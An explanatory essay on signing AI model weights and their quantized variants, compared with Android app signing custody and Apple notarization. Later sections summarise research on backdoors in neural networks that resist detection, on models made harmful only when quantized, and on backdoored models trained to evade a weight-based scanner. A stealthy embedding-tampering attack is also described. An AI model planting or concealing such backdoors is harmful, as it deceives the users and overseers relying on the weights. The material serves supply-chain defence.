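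The maker can also produce and sign every variant itself. IBM's *gguf* describes an automated system that already converts selected Granite models to the GGUF format, with 15 supported levels of precision for language models. The system records which versions of the conversion software worked, tests the results, and publishes them on Hugging Face. Separate workflows send them to Ollama and Docker Hub. According to IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models*, the company signs all its Granite 4.0 checkpoints on Hugging Face, so it has the means to sign the variants this system produces.

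Even so, other people make their own versions. In *granite-4.2-8b-GGUF*, the independent quantizer bartowski offers copies of a Granite model made with a later release of llama.cpp, the usual conversion program, than the one in IBM's table. Liu and Tsai found that bartowski's files for a smaller Granite model kept some parts at higher precision than the standard recipe for their format. People may well prefer such a version, but IBM can't usefully sign it without first checking somebody else's work. A maker's own variants therefore only reduce the problem.

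A signed record of the conversion would connect the two files. In the toy example, the catalog would sign a statement that it had turned the file with hash 18 into the file with hash 41, along with the method it used. The user would check three things:

- Larch's signature covers the file with hash 18.
- The catalog's signature covers the statement.
- The downloaded file has hash 41.

CoSAI describes linked signatures like these as the second of three maturity levels for model signing, above a plain signature on the files. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard that would track a model from its training data through quantization to each output. Liu and Tsai describe a later version that records the hashes of the original weights, the quantized file and the conversion tool, along with the error allowed in each layer.

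The record makes it easier to identify who lied, but the user still has to trust the catalog's statement that the second file was made from the first. Someone has to repeat the conversion to check that statement.

### Repeating the conversion

Liu and Tsai surveyed 198 popular GGUF repositories from 61 publishers to test whether outsiders could do that. For each repository, they read one file's header and the model page, looking for the source weights, the conversion program's version and build details, and any calibration data. Calibration data consists of statistics, gathered by running the model on sample text, that show which weights need the most precision.

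None of the repositories had all four, but this reflects the GGUF format as much as the publishers' habits. GGUF has no standard field for the build details, so no file could have passed on its header alone. The source weights and calibration data seemed obtainable for 148 of the repositories, and 19 model pages named the llama.cpp release.

In the trial rebuild, the researchers used only what the model pages disclosed and matched one of eight files, an 8-bit one. The files came from four repositories with unusually good documentation, one 4-bit and one 8-bit file from each. Two missing settings explained most of the failures. One was the exact recipe. The label on the page doesn't give it, because a file labelled "4-bit" may keep some parts at 8 bits or more, but anyone can read it from the finished file.

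The other setting concerns how arithmetic is rounded. Some processors can calculate a × b + c in one step and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. The slight difference in results can change the resulting scale. Suppose one machine used a scale of 0.1201 for Larch's weights and another used 0.1199. Dividing the weight 0.30 by the scale would give 2.498 on the first machine, which rounds to 2, and 2.502 on the second, which rounds to 3. Real differences between scales can be far smaller, but a model has billions of weights, and some will be close to a rounding boundary.

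Once the researchers supplied both settings, seven of the eight files matched on an x86 processor, the kind in most PCs, and five matched on an Arm processor. Two of the three Arm failures were harmless because the differing bytes stood for the same values. The file that failed on both processors came from an older release of llama.cpp, which adapts to the machine that builds it.

Liu and Tsai fixed the arithmetic with a compiler option that turns off the one-step calculation. All four formats they tested then came out identical on both kinds of processor. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the change raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance. A proposal to build the option into llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

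Calibration data was harder to reproduce. The researchers recomputed it for one model from the same sample text, and none of its 186 entries matched exactly. Using their version changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors, the arrays that hold the weights. So a converter who wants others to be able to check the result has to publish the calibration file itself.

### Is an approximate match good enough?

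If untampered conversions differ slightly, a checker might accept any file close to their own rebuild. Liu and Tsai also tested this approach, using a 4-bit copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Untampered builds from different machines disagreed on about 0.22% of the weights, usually by tiny amounts. Random tampering changed weights by larger steps, so it was detectable once enough weights had been altered. But a checker who didn't know which machine had made the file had to tolerate changes to just under 0.2% of the weights, or about two million edits.

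In a more careful attack, the researchers changed one row of the table that links words to numbers, using steps small enough to pass all their statistical tests. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried. This small demonstration shows that a close match doesn't rule out deliberate sabotage.

Liu and Tsai therefore recommend exact rebuilding. The converter would sign a manifest of everything it used. Independent rebuilders would repeat the conversion and post signed results to a transparency log, a public record that nobody can edit without being noticed. Most users would only read the results. One honest rebuilder is enough to expose a false conversion if honest conversions always produce the same bytes.

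Users also need to know whose weights the quantizer started from. Quantizers often convert the maker's release to a 16-bit GGUF file before quantizing it, so a rebuild may trace the quantized file only to the quantizer's own intermediate copy. For one model, Liu and Tsai also reproduced the intermediate file exactly from the maker's release. If Larch had signed that release, a user could trace the 4-bit file all the way back to Larch.

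Exact rebuilding can't help if the original weights are malicious. Researchers have built models that behave normally at full precision but harmfully once quantized. An honest rebuilder would reproduce the harmful file exactly, and a catalog that signed it would have signed a dangerous model even though it had done its own part correctly.

### What other catalogs sign

NVIDIA has the clearest working example of a catalog key for models, and other vendors are at earlier stages. Red Hat distributes other makers' models in its own registry. Red Hat's *ModelCar container images* lists Meta's Llama 4 Scout in its original form and at two lower precisions. A signature there would raise the same two difficulties as one in NGC, because the files come from a distributor and some differ from the ones Meta released.

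Red Hat's undated planning ticket, *Implement Model Signing and Security Process*, proposes signing the models that Red Hat packages. Its open questions include which signing technology to use, how much trust the process requires, and how to automate it starting from models on Hugging Face. Red Hat already signs its container images with its own product keys, and its product security team would have a role in the new process. Both facts suggest that the models would be signed in Red Hat's name, though the ticket doesn't settle this.

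A model on Docker Hub may carry the account name of a user who didn't make it. Docker shows users how to download an existing model and republish it under their own account name. If such a user signed the copy, the signature would identify the person who republished it. Unlike quantization, repackaging can leave the weights file unchanged. The file would then still match the hash in the maker's manifest, and CoSAI notes that a manifest with separate hashes lets users check only the files they need.

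The security company HiddenLayer reports that Google's Kaggle is adopting the OMS format as well, but the format doesn't determine whose name the signature will carry. CoSAI mentions AWS Signer, a managed service from Amazon, as an option for organisations that already use Amazon's cloud. Those customers can sign their own files with it, so its availability doesn't show that Amazon signs the models it distributes.

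## The view that only the publisher should hold the key

NVIDIA signs other makers' models in its own name, so a careful user can see who vouches for the files. Google, however, signs each Android app with the key that identifies that app, and the signature looks the same whether Google delivers what the developer wrote or something else. Mark Murphy, an Android developer who writes as CommonsWare, objected to this in an open letter to Google in September 2020, in response to Google's plan to make it compulsory for new apps. He did not object to developers choosing to let Google keep their keys.

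### "Don't" and "can't"

Whoever can use an app's signing key can change the app and sign the result, and phones will accept it as they would the original. Google had promised that it did not and would not modify an app's code without the developer's knowledge and approval. Murphy noticed that Google had written "don't" and "will not" where it could have written "can't" and "cannot". In the letter, he calls this a policy of forbearance, which a company can drop at any time without warning. He asks Google either to explain what makes alteration technically impossible or to say whether it is seeking laws against alteration.

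Murphy was not much troubled by the thought of Google altering apps for its own benefit, for instance to slow down a competitor's. The worry was that a government could make Google do it. In the letter's example, a repressive regime wants to read the encrypted messages of a minority group's leaders:

1. The regime tells Google that it can do business in the country only if it distributes altered versions of certain apps.
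2. Google gives the regime each new version of a messaging app before release, and uses its app review process as an excuse for the delay.
3. The regime adds code that copies messages from the app's own screens, where they are readable.
4. Google signs the altered app with the app's usual key.
5. Google sends it to the people the regime has named, and everyone else gets the genuine app.

The last step makes the scheme hard to discover. If every user received the altered app, somebody would eventually take it apart and find the added code, but if only forty people receive it, the developer can download the app, find nothing wrong and tell everyone so. Google lets developers download the APKs it builds from their upload, but Murphy points out that it could show them one set and deliver another, much as it already serves different web pages to different people.

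Being unable to alter apps would also protect Google. While enrolment was optional, Google could tell a government that it could not alter a particular app because the developer had kept the key. Murphy argues in the letter that the new requirement takes away this excuse.

How likely this is depends on how Google would respond to pressure. Murphy cites Project Dragonfly, Google's abandoned plan for a censored search engine in China, as a sign of what its executives were willing to consider, but adds that some of its engineers seemed to resist. XDA Developers' *Why Google Play’s APK replacement is scaring some security experts*, a 2021 account of the dispute, considers such coercion incredibly unlikely because Google tends to leave troublesome markets instead of adapting to them. Both views are guesses about how Google would behave, and Murphy objects that users have nothing firmer to rely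 on.

### What a developer's own key prevents

Murphy concedes that a government could also try this when developers sign their own apps, but lists several obstacles. Google could not sign the altered app with the developer's key, so it would need a different one. A developer who monitored the keys on copies of the app in circulation could then spot the change. Phones that already had the app would refuse the altered version as an update, so only people installing the app for the first time would be at risk.

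The regime could pressure the developer instead. But a developer who publishes through a store doesn't choose which user gets which file, so everyone would get the altered file, and someone would be more likely to find the change. To target individuals, the regime would need the developer to sign the altered file and the store to deliver it only to them.

This reasoning is sound, but it concerns how far an alteration would spread and has little bearing on who would give in. A lone developer living under the regime may have much less power to refuse than Google has. The obstacles also depend on the phone's signature check, which is part of Android, and Google writes Android too. Tampering with the operating system would be a bigger undertaking than altering one app, but that possibility means even "cannot" depends on some trust in Google.

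Developers also had practical reasons to want to hold their keys. XDA Developers describes a developer who wants the user who reported a bug to test a possible fix. A developer who holds the key can send a test copy that installs over the existing app. If only Google holds the key, the user must first uninstall the app, which may delete the data that was causing the bug.

### Signing every variant before upload

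Google's main technical reason for holding the keys is that it builds a version of each app for each kind of phone. Murphy answered that developers could build and sign all the versions themselves. Google's free program for building them, bundletool, already runs on developers' computers and can sign what it builds. The developer would then upload the signed files in a ZIP archive, which the letter calls an "App Assortment".

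The number of files to sign is manageable because recent phones can install an app in pieces. Suppose Larch, the small lab from earlier examples, makes an app for three screen densities, two processor types and ten languages. It needs a base file and one piece for each option, or 1 + 3 + 2 + 10 = 16 files. Each phone downloads the base and the pieces that suit it. Phones older than Android 5.0 can't combine pieces, so to support them Larch would need a complete file for every combination, up to 3 × 2 × 10 = 60. A program can sign 16 or 60 files in one run.

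Google staff responded in a video session in November 2020, parts of which Murphy transcribed in CommonsWare's *Initial Responses to Uncomfortable Questions* (2020). Iurii Makhno explained that bundletool does not change an app's compiled code, except that it sometimes merges code files for very old phones. Developers could confirm this by installing the app and comparing the code. Murphy replied that Google's servers could change the files after bundletool had finished, and that bundletool itself had never been the concern. A developer can inspect only some of the copies that Google delivers.

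Kaliciński, who was also on the panel, said that the company had heard from developers who didn't want it to manage their keys and was looking into options. He said these probably wouldn't include uploading variants that were already signed, because that would make publishing harder. Murphy found this surprising, because an app bundle is itself a ZIP file, so the upload would be just as easy, though a few megabytes larger.

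Murphy seems to have the stronger argument. Draschbacher and Maar, of Graz University of Technology, later reached the same view in *Manifest Problems*, their study of Google's eventual answer. They reason that a store would have to build the files itself only if the developer could not know in advance which kinds of phone to build for. In fact, the variants are combinations of parts that the developer has already supplied. The one possible advantage they see in building on the server is that the store can add new features to apps uploaded long ago. They regard that as a drawback too, since it means changing an app after its developer has finished with it.

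### Google's reply: code transparency

Google responded in June 2021, about a month before the new requirement took effect. *The future of Android App Bundles is here* (Elliott, 2021) presented code transparency as an optional way to check that the code on a phone matches what the developer built and signed. Google would still hold the app signing key, but the developer would add a second signature, made with a key that Google never receives.

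Android Developers' *Code transparency for app bundles* describes the procedure. For Larch's app, it works as follows:

1. Larch builds its app bundle.
2. Bundletool hashes each file of compiled code in the bundle and lists the results.
3. Larch signs the list with its code transparency key and puts the signed list inside the bundle.
4. Larch uploads the bundle to Google Play.
5. Google builds the APKs, copies the signed list into the main one, and signs them all with the app signing key.
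6. Anyone who wants to check a copy of the app runs bundletool, which verifies the list's signature and compares the hashes. It also prints a fingerprint of the key that signed the list, for comparison with the one Larch has published.

The signed list is a manifest like the one in the OMS format for models, but it covers only the code files. If c₁ to cₙ are the code files and p₁ to pₙ their paths, the list is L = {(p₁, H(c₁)), …, (pₙ, H(cₙ))} and the signature is t = Sign(code transparency key, L). A copy of the app passes if Verify(Larch's public key, L, t) succeeds and every code file in the copy is in L with the right hash. For a nearly empty test app, CommonsWare's *Inside Code Transparency* shows a list with three entries. The list leaves out images, text, settings and the app's manifest file, which lists the app's components and permissions for Android.

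CommonsWare's *Initial Thoughts on Code Transparency* welcomed the scheme as more than Murphy had expected, then identified a basic weakness. Google builds and signs the APKs, so it can leave the list out. Android doesn't look for the list when it installs an app, and Murphy knew of no law or contract that obliged Google to include it. What a user would notice depends on what the user already knows:

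| What the platform delivers | User who knows that Larch uses the scheme, and has its key | User who knows neither |
|---|---|---|
| Altered code with Larch's original list | Check fails | Check fails |
| Altered code with no list | The missing list is a warning | Looks like an ordinary app without the scheme |
| Altered code with a new list signed by another key | Fingerprint is wrong | Check succeeds |
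| Original code with other files altered | Check succeeds | Check succeeds |

The scheme works for everybody in the first row, so a platform that wanted to deceive people would avoid that case. In the next two rows, users are safe only if they have learned from Larch itself what to expect. Google acknowledges this in its instructions and tells developers to publish their key through a separate secure channel, but it did not provide one.

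A member of a developers' mailing list suggested that the app could check its own list the first time it ran. Murphy replied that whoever builds and signs the app could remove that check or make it always succeed. Developers could disguise the check to make it harder to tamper with thousands of apps at once, but this would not stop an intelligence agency interested in only a few.

### Twenty-one apps

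Draschbacher and Maar measured how many developers used code transparency. They examined about 3.3 million free apps from Google Play, collected in April 2023, and about 230,000 from Huawei's store, collected a year later. Of the 1,528,310 Google Play apps that had come from bundles, 21 contained a signed list, or about one in 73,000. None of the Huawei apps contained a signed list.

Even 21 overstates the interest, because eleven of the apps were add-ons to a single mapping program, four more came from one company, and three were nearly identical share-trading apps from French banks. The researchers concluded that only four teams of developers in the whole collection had been aware of both the problem and Google's remedy. They blame the low number largely on the scheme being optional and on a fault in bundletool that makes the check fail on some unaltered apps that keep code in unusual places.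 Of 6,648 popular apps they examined separately, 21.7% could not have used the scheme because of this fault. Most of those contained an advertising library from Facebook that triggers it.

The study also tested whether the scheme would protect a developer who did use it. The researchers imagined an attacker able to sign with the app's key, as a store can, and looked for ways to change an app's behaviour while still passing the check. They found several, mainly because the list omits files that can affect what an app does. In one test, they altered Microsoft Loop, a collaboration app that uses code transparency, so that it opened with a fake login screen. The altered app still passed Bundletool's check that the code was unchanged. The researchers didn't have the real signing key, so they couldn't reproduce a store's position exactly, but the code transparency check doesn't depend on that key.

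Some attacks would work on any app, but another works only if the app keeps part of its program outside the files that the list covers. Apps built with tools that target several kinds of phone often do this. Among the popular apps, 3,467 (52.2%) would have been open to this attack had they adopted the scheme. That figure comes from an automatic search for suitable files, not from attacking each app, so some of the apps counted might not be possible to take over in practice.

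Extending the list to cover every file would be difficult because bundletool changes some of the omitted files when it builds the APKs, so the developer can't sign their final versions beforehand. Code transparency therefore leaves out files that the platform changes, a gap that signing the finished variants would avoid.

The remaining design flaw is that users have no trusted place to find a developer's key. The two researchers, both specialists, could confirm the keys of the eleven mapping add-ons from the host program's public source code. They found no trustworthy statement of the right key for the other ten apps, although the developers had taken the unusual step of adopting the scheme. The researchers wrote to the support addresses but had received no replies after three months, so they could not confirm that the signatures were the developers' own.

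The researchers could not tell from the survey whether any store had removed a list, because an app whose developer never used the scheme looks the same as one whose list the store removed. To find out, they would have had to contact the developers of almost 3.5 million apps. They recommend making the scheme compulsory, so that a missing list would always be suspicious, and creating a standard public registry of keys.

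### A platform's changes to other people's apps

Draschbacher and Maar also note that Google did add code to other developers' apps, for a harmless purpose. In 2022 it introduced archiving, which replaces a rarely used app with a small placeholder that keeps the user's data and can download the full app again. Bundletool generates the placeholder by default, and it is signed with the same app signing key as the full app. According to the researchers, this was the first time a store had used its new power to change what apps do.

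At first the placeholders contained no code transparency list, even if the full app had one. Since October 2022, bundletool has added the hash of the placeholder's code to every list it makes. Developers who use the scheme therefore sign for code that Google wrote and whose source it has not disclosed. Archiving is useful, and the study doesn't suggest that it harms anyone. But Google promised not to modify code without the developer's knowledge and approval, and it is debatable whether a default setting in a tool counts as either.

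Google has since adopted a stricter standard for its own software. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* announced that every production Android app Google releases after 1 May 2026 will have an entry in a transparency log. Google acknowledges there that a valid signature does not show that the author meant to release a file, since a thief or an insider might have signed it. The log would not stop Google from breaking its promise and making a special version of one of its apps for a single target, but anyone who checked that version would find its log entry missing. At launch, the log did not cover other companies' apps on Google Play. A Google engineer said in Help Net Security's *Google expands Android Binary Transparency to counter supply chain attacks* that the company was working to extend the log to them.

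### What publishers take on by keeping the key

Murphy says little in the letter about what happens when developers look after keys badly. Google argues for custody because developers lose and leak keys, and Draschbacher and Maar also mention a 2022 leak of keys belonging to Android phone manufacturers, which let attackers install apps with system-level privileges on the affected phones. Anyone arguing fairly for publisher-held keys has to accept that some publishers will lose control of their keys, and that some will never replace a key whose signature method has grown weak.

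The hardest drawback to remove is that users don't know which key to expect. An Android signature doesn't prove who the developer is, and *Mixed Signals* found that app authors can hide their identity, on purpose or by mistake. A publisher-held key fully protects only people who got the public key from the publisher, and the Graz researchers' unanswered emails suggest that this may be rare.

A registry of keys would help, but somebody has to run it. Google is building something close to one for Android developers, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, reports that it expands worldwide in January 2027. The campaign group Keep Android Open, which opposes the scheme, says developers will have to prove their identity, provide evidence of their signing key and list their apps. That could connect keys to real people, but users who want protection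 against Google can't rely on a list that Google maintains.

Holding the key is easier in some ways for a model publisher than it was for an Android developer. A publisher that loses its key can still send updates to existing users. The OMS format also lets publishers use what they already have. According to the OpenSSF, it accepts plain keys, certificates that publishers issue to themselves, and short-lived keys tied to an account. IBM signs its Granite models with short-lived keys tied to its own login service, so no hub can sign as IBM, and IBM has no long-lived key to lose. However, IBM warns that the feature may change in ways that break existing uses. A small lab without its own login service would have to rely on someone else's.

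### Weights that nobody needs to rebuild

A hub that delivers weights unchanged doesn't need the publisher's keys, whereas Google could at least say that it needed them to build the files. IBM signs Granite 4.0 and distributes it through its own platform and about ten others, including Hugging Face, Kaggle, Docker Hub and NVIDIA's NIM. If each platform signed instead, users would need to trust a different signer in each place. With IBM's signature, they can check for the same signer wherever the files are unmodified. Converted copies need their own signatures, but Murphy's proposal works for those too, because a publisher can produce and sign its own variants before uploading anything.

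A hub that asked for Larch's key would therefore be asking for the power to alter the model, while offering less in return than Google does. It could not claim to need the key to distribute the model, though it could offer convenience and safekeeping, which matter to a lab that would not otherwise sign.

### Weights that nobody can read

People who suspect that an app has been altered can take it apart. Murphy remarks that developers who try to prevent this fight a losing battle. That is good for users in this case, because a specialist who obtains one of the forty altered copies can probably find the added code. Someone who obtained altered weights would have billions of numbers and no obvious way to tell which ones were harmful.

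Researchers have proved that backdoors in some kinds of network can't be detected. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) showed that a dishonest trainer could hide a backdoor in certain simple models so that no efficient test would find it, even with access to the weights and training data. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proved that a backdoor in a class of deep networks can evade every possible test, including tests with unlimited computing power.

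The proof compares two training procedures, one honest and one that plants a backdoor. Each involves chance, so each could produce many different models. The total variation distance between the two procedures, ε, is the largest difference any test can have between its probability of flagging a backdoored model and its probability of flagging an honest one. If a model is equally likely to be honest or backdoored, the best possible guesser is right with probability (1 + ε)/2, which is 50.5% when ε is 0.01. In the construction, the first layer of the network condenses n input numbers into m, and ε is roughly proportional to √(m/n), so a layer that condenses more hides the backdoor better.

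The backdoor is a secret change, z, that its owner can add to any input x with almost no effect on the output. The owner can therefore find pairs of very different inputs that produce nearly the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can feasibly find such pairs.

These results don't settle the question for hubs. The 2026 proof requires a first layer of random numbers that training never adjusts, and limits on how sharply the later layers respond to changes. Ordinary language models are not designed this way. The proof also assumes someone who controls the training from the start, whereas a hub receives finished weights and would have to alter them or train a replacement. Bogdanov and colleagues mention related work on image classifiers that someone else has already trained. That is closer to a hub's situation, but its guarantee holds only against tests with limited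 computing power.

Backdoors in large models are also hard to detect in practice. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, spent several years funding attempts to detect backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), found that examining the weights worked best on smaller models, with known examples for comparison, and much worse on large and complex ones. Working backwards to find the trigger was more successful but took far more computation. The report describes large language models as an unsolved problem.

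Later work is more encouraging. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presented research towards a practical scanner for models with public weights. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026), Khilar recovered part of the trigger phrase from all 14 ordinary backdoored models tested, without running them. The method compares a suspect model with the trusted base model it was fine-tuned from, and with a few clean models made from the same base.

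But the 14 models were small, with fewer than 400 million parameters each, and the attackers in those tests were not trying to evade the method. When Khilar trained eight backdoored models to evade it, the method failed on all eight, and the backdoors worked as well as before. A government with the resources to compel a hub could presumably do the same. For now, a user who has only the delivered file can't count on inspection to reveal a deliberate change.

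A user who also has the true hash, perhaps from Larch's own website, can compare hashes instead of inspecting the model. This is easier for models than for Android apps, because everyone is supposed to receive identical files. The comparison would reveal a substitution even if the hub held Larch's key and had signed the altered copy, but only to users who checked.

### Is the argument stronger for weights?

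Murphy's case against handing over the key seems stronger for models than for apps, because the publisher gains less by giving it up and users are less likely to find out what an altered file does. The coercion scenario applies less directly to models. An altered messaging app can send its user's messages to a government. Model weights are only numbers, and they can't contact anyone by themselves if their file format contains no program. A government might instead want a model that gave certain people slanted answers or wrote insecure code for them. A model running as an agent with access to files and the internet could do more direct harm.

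The protection that Murphy wanted to keep is also weaker for models because, unlike Android phones, typical model loaders don't keep a record of who signed a model. Even if Larch kept its own key, a dishonest hub could alter the weights, delete Larch's signature file and deliver the model unsigned, as a store can delete a code transparency list. Most models are unsigned, so few users would find that odd. Larch's signature would protect only users who had learned from Larch to expect it and whose software refused to load the model without it.

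## The view that publisher and platform should both sign: Apple notarization

A publisher's signature does little good if the user's software loads unsigned files anyway. When someone opens a newly downloaded app from outside Apple's store, macOS normally requires both the developer's signature and a notarization ticket, which Apple signs and issues after scanning that exact version of the app. The developer keeps the signing key, and Apple's signature doesn't replace the developer's. A model hub could similarly countersign what its publishers have signed.

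### From the developer's key to the first launch

Apple signs the apps in its App Store itself, as Apple's *App code signing process in macOS* explains. Developers who distribute Mac apps elsewhere, such as on their own websites, sign with their own keys, which Apple certifies with a Developer ID certificate. Apple introduced notarization for these apps in 2018. According to Apple's *Notarizing macOS software before distribution*, macOS 10.15 and later require it for anything built after 1 June 2019.

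Suppose Larch, the small lab from earlier examples, offers a Mac app on its website:

1. Larch generates a key pair on its own computer, and Apple issues a certificate for the public key.
2. Larch builds the app and signs it. The signing tool hashes the parts of the app, lists the hashes and then hashes the list. The final hash, called the code hash below, identifies this exact build.
3. Larch uploads a copy of the signed app to Apple's notary service.
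4. An automated system scans the app for malicious content and looks for faults in the signature.
5. If the system finds no problem, Apple issues a ticket for the app and also publishes the ticket online.
6. Larch can attach the ticket to the app, so that Macs can check it without an internet connection. Larch then distributes the app however it likes.
7. When a user first opens the app, a part of macOS called Gatekeeper checks Larch's signature and Apple's ticket, then asks the user to confirm.

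The scan rarely delays a release. In the 2019 conference talk *All About Notarization*, an Apple engineer reported that the company had answered 99% of submissions within 15 minutes.

Mothers Ruin's *Notarization Tickets*, which infers the ticket format from real tickets, describes a ticket as an Apple-signed list of code hashes. Let c be the code hash of Larch's app and T be the list in the ticket. Larch's signature is d = Sign(Larch's key, c) and Apple's is a = Sign(Apple's ticket key, T). The Mac computes the code hash of the downloaded app, giving c′. It accepts the app if Verify(Larch's public key, c′, d) and Verify(Apple's public key, T, a) both succeed and c′ is in T. Attaching the ticket doesn't invalidate Larch's signature, because the signature check ignores the place where the ticket is stored.

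According to Apple, the ticket shows that Apple has received a copy of the code and found no known malware in it. It doesn't show that Larch wanted to release the app. Apple says that signing and notarization work independently and that different parties can do them. The Eclectic Light Company's *Should apps and command tools be notarized?* suggests that a business might have a tool notarized for its own staff if the developer hasn't. Every identical copy then counts as notarized too, because Apple looks up notarization by code hash.

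A drawback of this freedom is that a thief with Larch's signing key could sign a malicious app and presumably submit it through another Apple account, leaving only the scan to stop it. Larch might find out afterwards, since Apple keeps an audit trail of the software distributed under each developer's key.

### What Apple can block and what it can't sign

Apple can refuse to issue a ticket, which stops a new version from opening normally. It can also revoke a ticket, which blocks one version without affecting the developer's other software. *Programmatically Detected if a Notarization Ticket has been Revoked*, a post on Apple's developer forum, describes apps that Gatekeeper would not run even though their developer signatures were still valid.

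Revoking a developer's certificate does more damage than blocking a single app, because it blocks all the software signed with that certificate. The Eclectic Light Company's *Code signatures* (2020) gives HP's printer software as an example. Before notarization, revocation was Apple's main remedy, and Apple could use it only after somebody had found the malware. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why notarize apps?* points out that Apple now has a copy of every notarized app and knows its code hash, so it can block a bad one faster.

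Apple can't alter Larch's app and sign the result with Larch's key, because it doesn't have the key. Apps in the App Store lack this protection because Apple makes the signatures there. Some developers outside the store have also given it up for convenience. Apple's *Cloud-managed certificates* describes an option in which the certificates are managed remotely and Xcode, Apple's programming tool, signs through the cloud. Apple could presumably make both signatures for apps signed this way.

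Apple could impersonate Larch even without Larch's key. Apple issues the certificates, so it could certify a new key in Larch's name, sign an altered app with that key and notarize the app. Gatekeeper would accept it, and a user could notice the impersonation only by comparing the new certificate with the old one.

OpenAI's instructions for businesses show how easily they can skip that comparison. After changing its Mac signing certificate in 2026, OpenAI explained that companies that allowed its apps by Team ID, the identifier Apple gives each developer, might not need to change anything, while those that checked the certificate's fingerprint had to update the fingerprint. The Team ID rule is easier, but it would also accept any other certificate that Apple issued under the same ID.

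Apple also writes Gatekeeper and could change what it accepts, so the two signatures protect Mac users much better against outsiders than against Apple. Apple's *Gatekeeper and runtime protection in macOS* notes that users can give up this protection by overriding Gatekeeper for a particular app or turning it off completely, unless their employer prevents this.

Checking an app only when it first opens leaves another gap. SC Media's *macOS Gatekeeper vulnerability allows app replacement* (2026) reports that Talal Haj Bakry and Tommy Mysk replaced downloaded apps with malicious versions after their first launch, and macOS didn't ask the user to approve the change. The attacker needed to be running code on the Mac already, but didn't need administrator rights. Apple reportedly closed the issue because overwriting the whole app makes it a locally built one, which these checks don't cover. Software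 that verified a model only after downloading it would have a similar gap. It could verify the model at every load instead, but would have to hash the weights each time.

### Malware that Apple notarized

The first known case of Apple notarizing malware came in August 2020. Attackers used a site that imitated Homebrew, a popular source of Mac software, to offer a fake Flash Player update that installed adware. Intego's *Apple notarizes dozens of Mac malware samples* reports more than 40 samples, signed under at least three Developer IDs.

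*Notarized Mac Malware* (2020) quotes the researcher Patrick Wardle, who found that Apple revoked the certificates on Friday 28 August but the site was distributing new notarized versions by Sunday. MacRumors' *Apple's Notarization Process Repeatedly Approved Malware for Mac* (2020) reports that Apple said it had revoked the malicious variant and disabled the developer's account. Intego notes that an attacker can then register a new Developer ID and try again.

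Apple took much longer to stop ChillyHell, a program that gives attackers remote control of a Mac. In *ChillyHell*, Saljooki and Zirnhelt (2025) of the security company Jamf describe a sample that Apple notarized in 2021. It had been publicly available on Dropbox since that year, and its notarization was still valid when Jamf found it in 2025. Mandiant, another security company, had linked the sample's developer account to the malware in a private 2023 report. Apple quickly revoked the certificates once Jamf contacted it.

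In July 2025, Jamf found at least three notarized samples of malware that steals passwords and other data, all from one developer account. *Notarized Atomic Stealer (AMOS)* (2025) quotes Jamf's finding that Apple appeared to have revoked the certificate after Jamf reported it.

That December, *From ClickFix to code signed* (Xhaflaire, 2025) described another notarized stealer, disguised as an installer for a messaging app. The app only downloaded and ran a script, which did the harm, so Apple could have scanned every file in the app without seeing the malicious part. None of the app's code hashes were on Apple's revocation list when Jamf checked, but Apple revoked the certificate after Jamf reported the account.

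In the three cases from 2025, Apple acted after outsiders found the malware. Revocation worked well once somebody reported the malware, but ChillyHell stayed notarized for about four years because nobody reported it. These cases don't show how often the scan fails, since nobody can count undiscovered malware. In *Why notarize apps?*, the Eclectic Light Company judged that notarization had deterred malware makers from abusing it, but in 2026 the company warned that fraudulent apps are "commonly notarised".

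### When OpenAI's signing key may have leaked

The second signature proved more useful when a publisher feared that someone had stolen its key. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports that on 31 March 2026, an automated process that signed the company's Mac apps downloaded a malicious version of Axios, a common programming library. The process had access to OpenAI's signing certificate and notarization material. OpenAI thought the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate but decided to replace it anyway.

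With only one signature, OpenAI would have had to choose between revoking the certificate at once, which could have stopped users from installing or first opening genuine apps, and waiting, which would have let a thief sign convincing fakes. Instead, OpenAI blocked new notarizations under the old certificate and set full revocation for 8 May, about four weeks after its announcement. Until then, Macs would by default have refused any new fake signed with the old key, because it would have had no notarization ticket. OpenAI also reviewed past notarizations under the certificate and found no unexpected ones.

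OpenAI soon needed the same remedy again. On 13 May, its *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reported that malware on two employees' devices had reached code repositories containing signing certificates. The company again stopped new notarizations first and gave Mac users until 12 June to update.

The Axios incident also showed that one intruder could have taken everything needed to sign an app and submit it to Apple, because the automated process had access to all of it. If nobody had noticed, the intruder could have signed a fake app and asked Apple for a ticket, with only Apple's scan to stop it. A second signature protects much better if an intruder has to break into a separate system to get it.

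### A hub that countersigns models

A hub could adapt Apple's scheme to models and require the uploader to log in as the publisher:

1. Larch signs its model's manifest with a key that only Larch can use, and puts the public key on its own website.
2. Larch logs in to its hub account and uploads the model, manifest and signature.
3. The hub checks that the signature matches the public key it has on record for Larch.
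4. The hub hashes the files and compares them with the manifest. It also checks that it allows their formats and scans them for malware.
5. The hub signs a short statement containing the manifest's hash, the date and the checks it carried out.
6. The user's loader checks both signatures and compares the files with the manifest. It refuses to load the model if anything is missing or doesn't match.

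Larch signs the manifest, which lists the hash of every file. The hub signs the manifest's hash together with its own record of the date and checks. The loader accepts the model only if both signatures are valid and every file matches its hash in the manifest. As with Apple's tickets, the hub's signature would remain valid for an identical copy on another site.

The table shows whether a loader would accept a doctored model under three rules, assuming that the loader already has the correct public keys and that a hub signing alone would accept anything from a logged-in account.

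| What the attacker has | Only Larch must sign | Only the hub must sign | Both must sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larch's account password | Refused | Accepted | Refused |
| Larch's signing key | Accepted | Refused | Refused |
| The hub's signing key | Refused | Accepted | Refused |
| Larch's password and signing key | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted, unless the hub's checks catch it |
| Larch's signing key and the hub's | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

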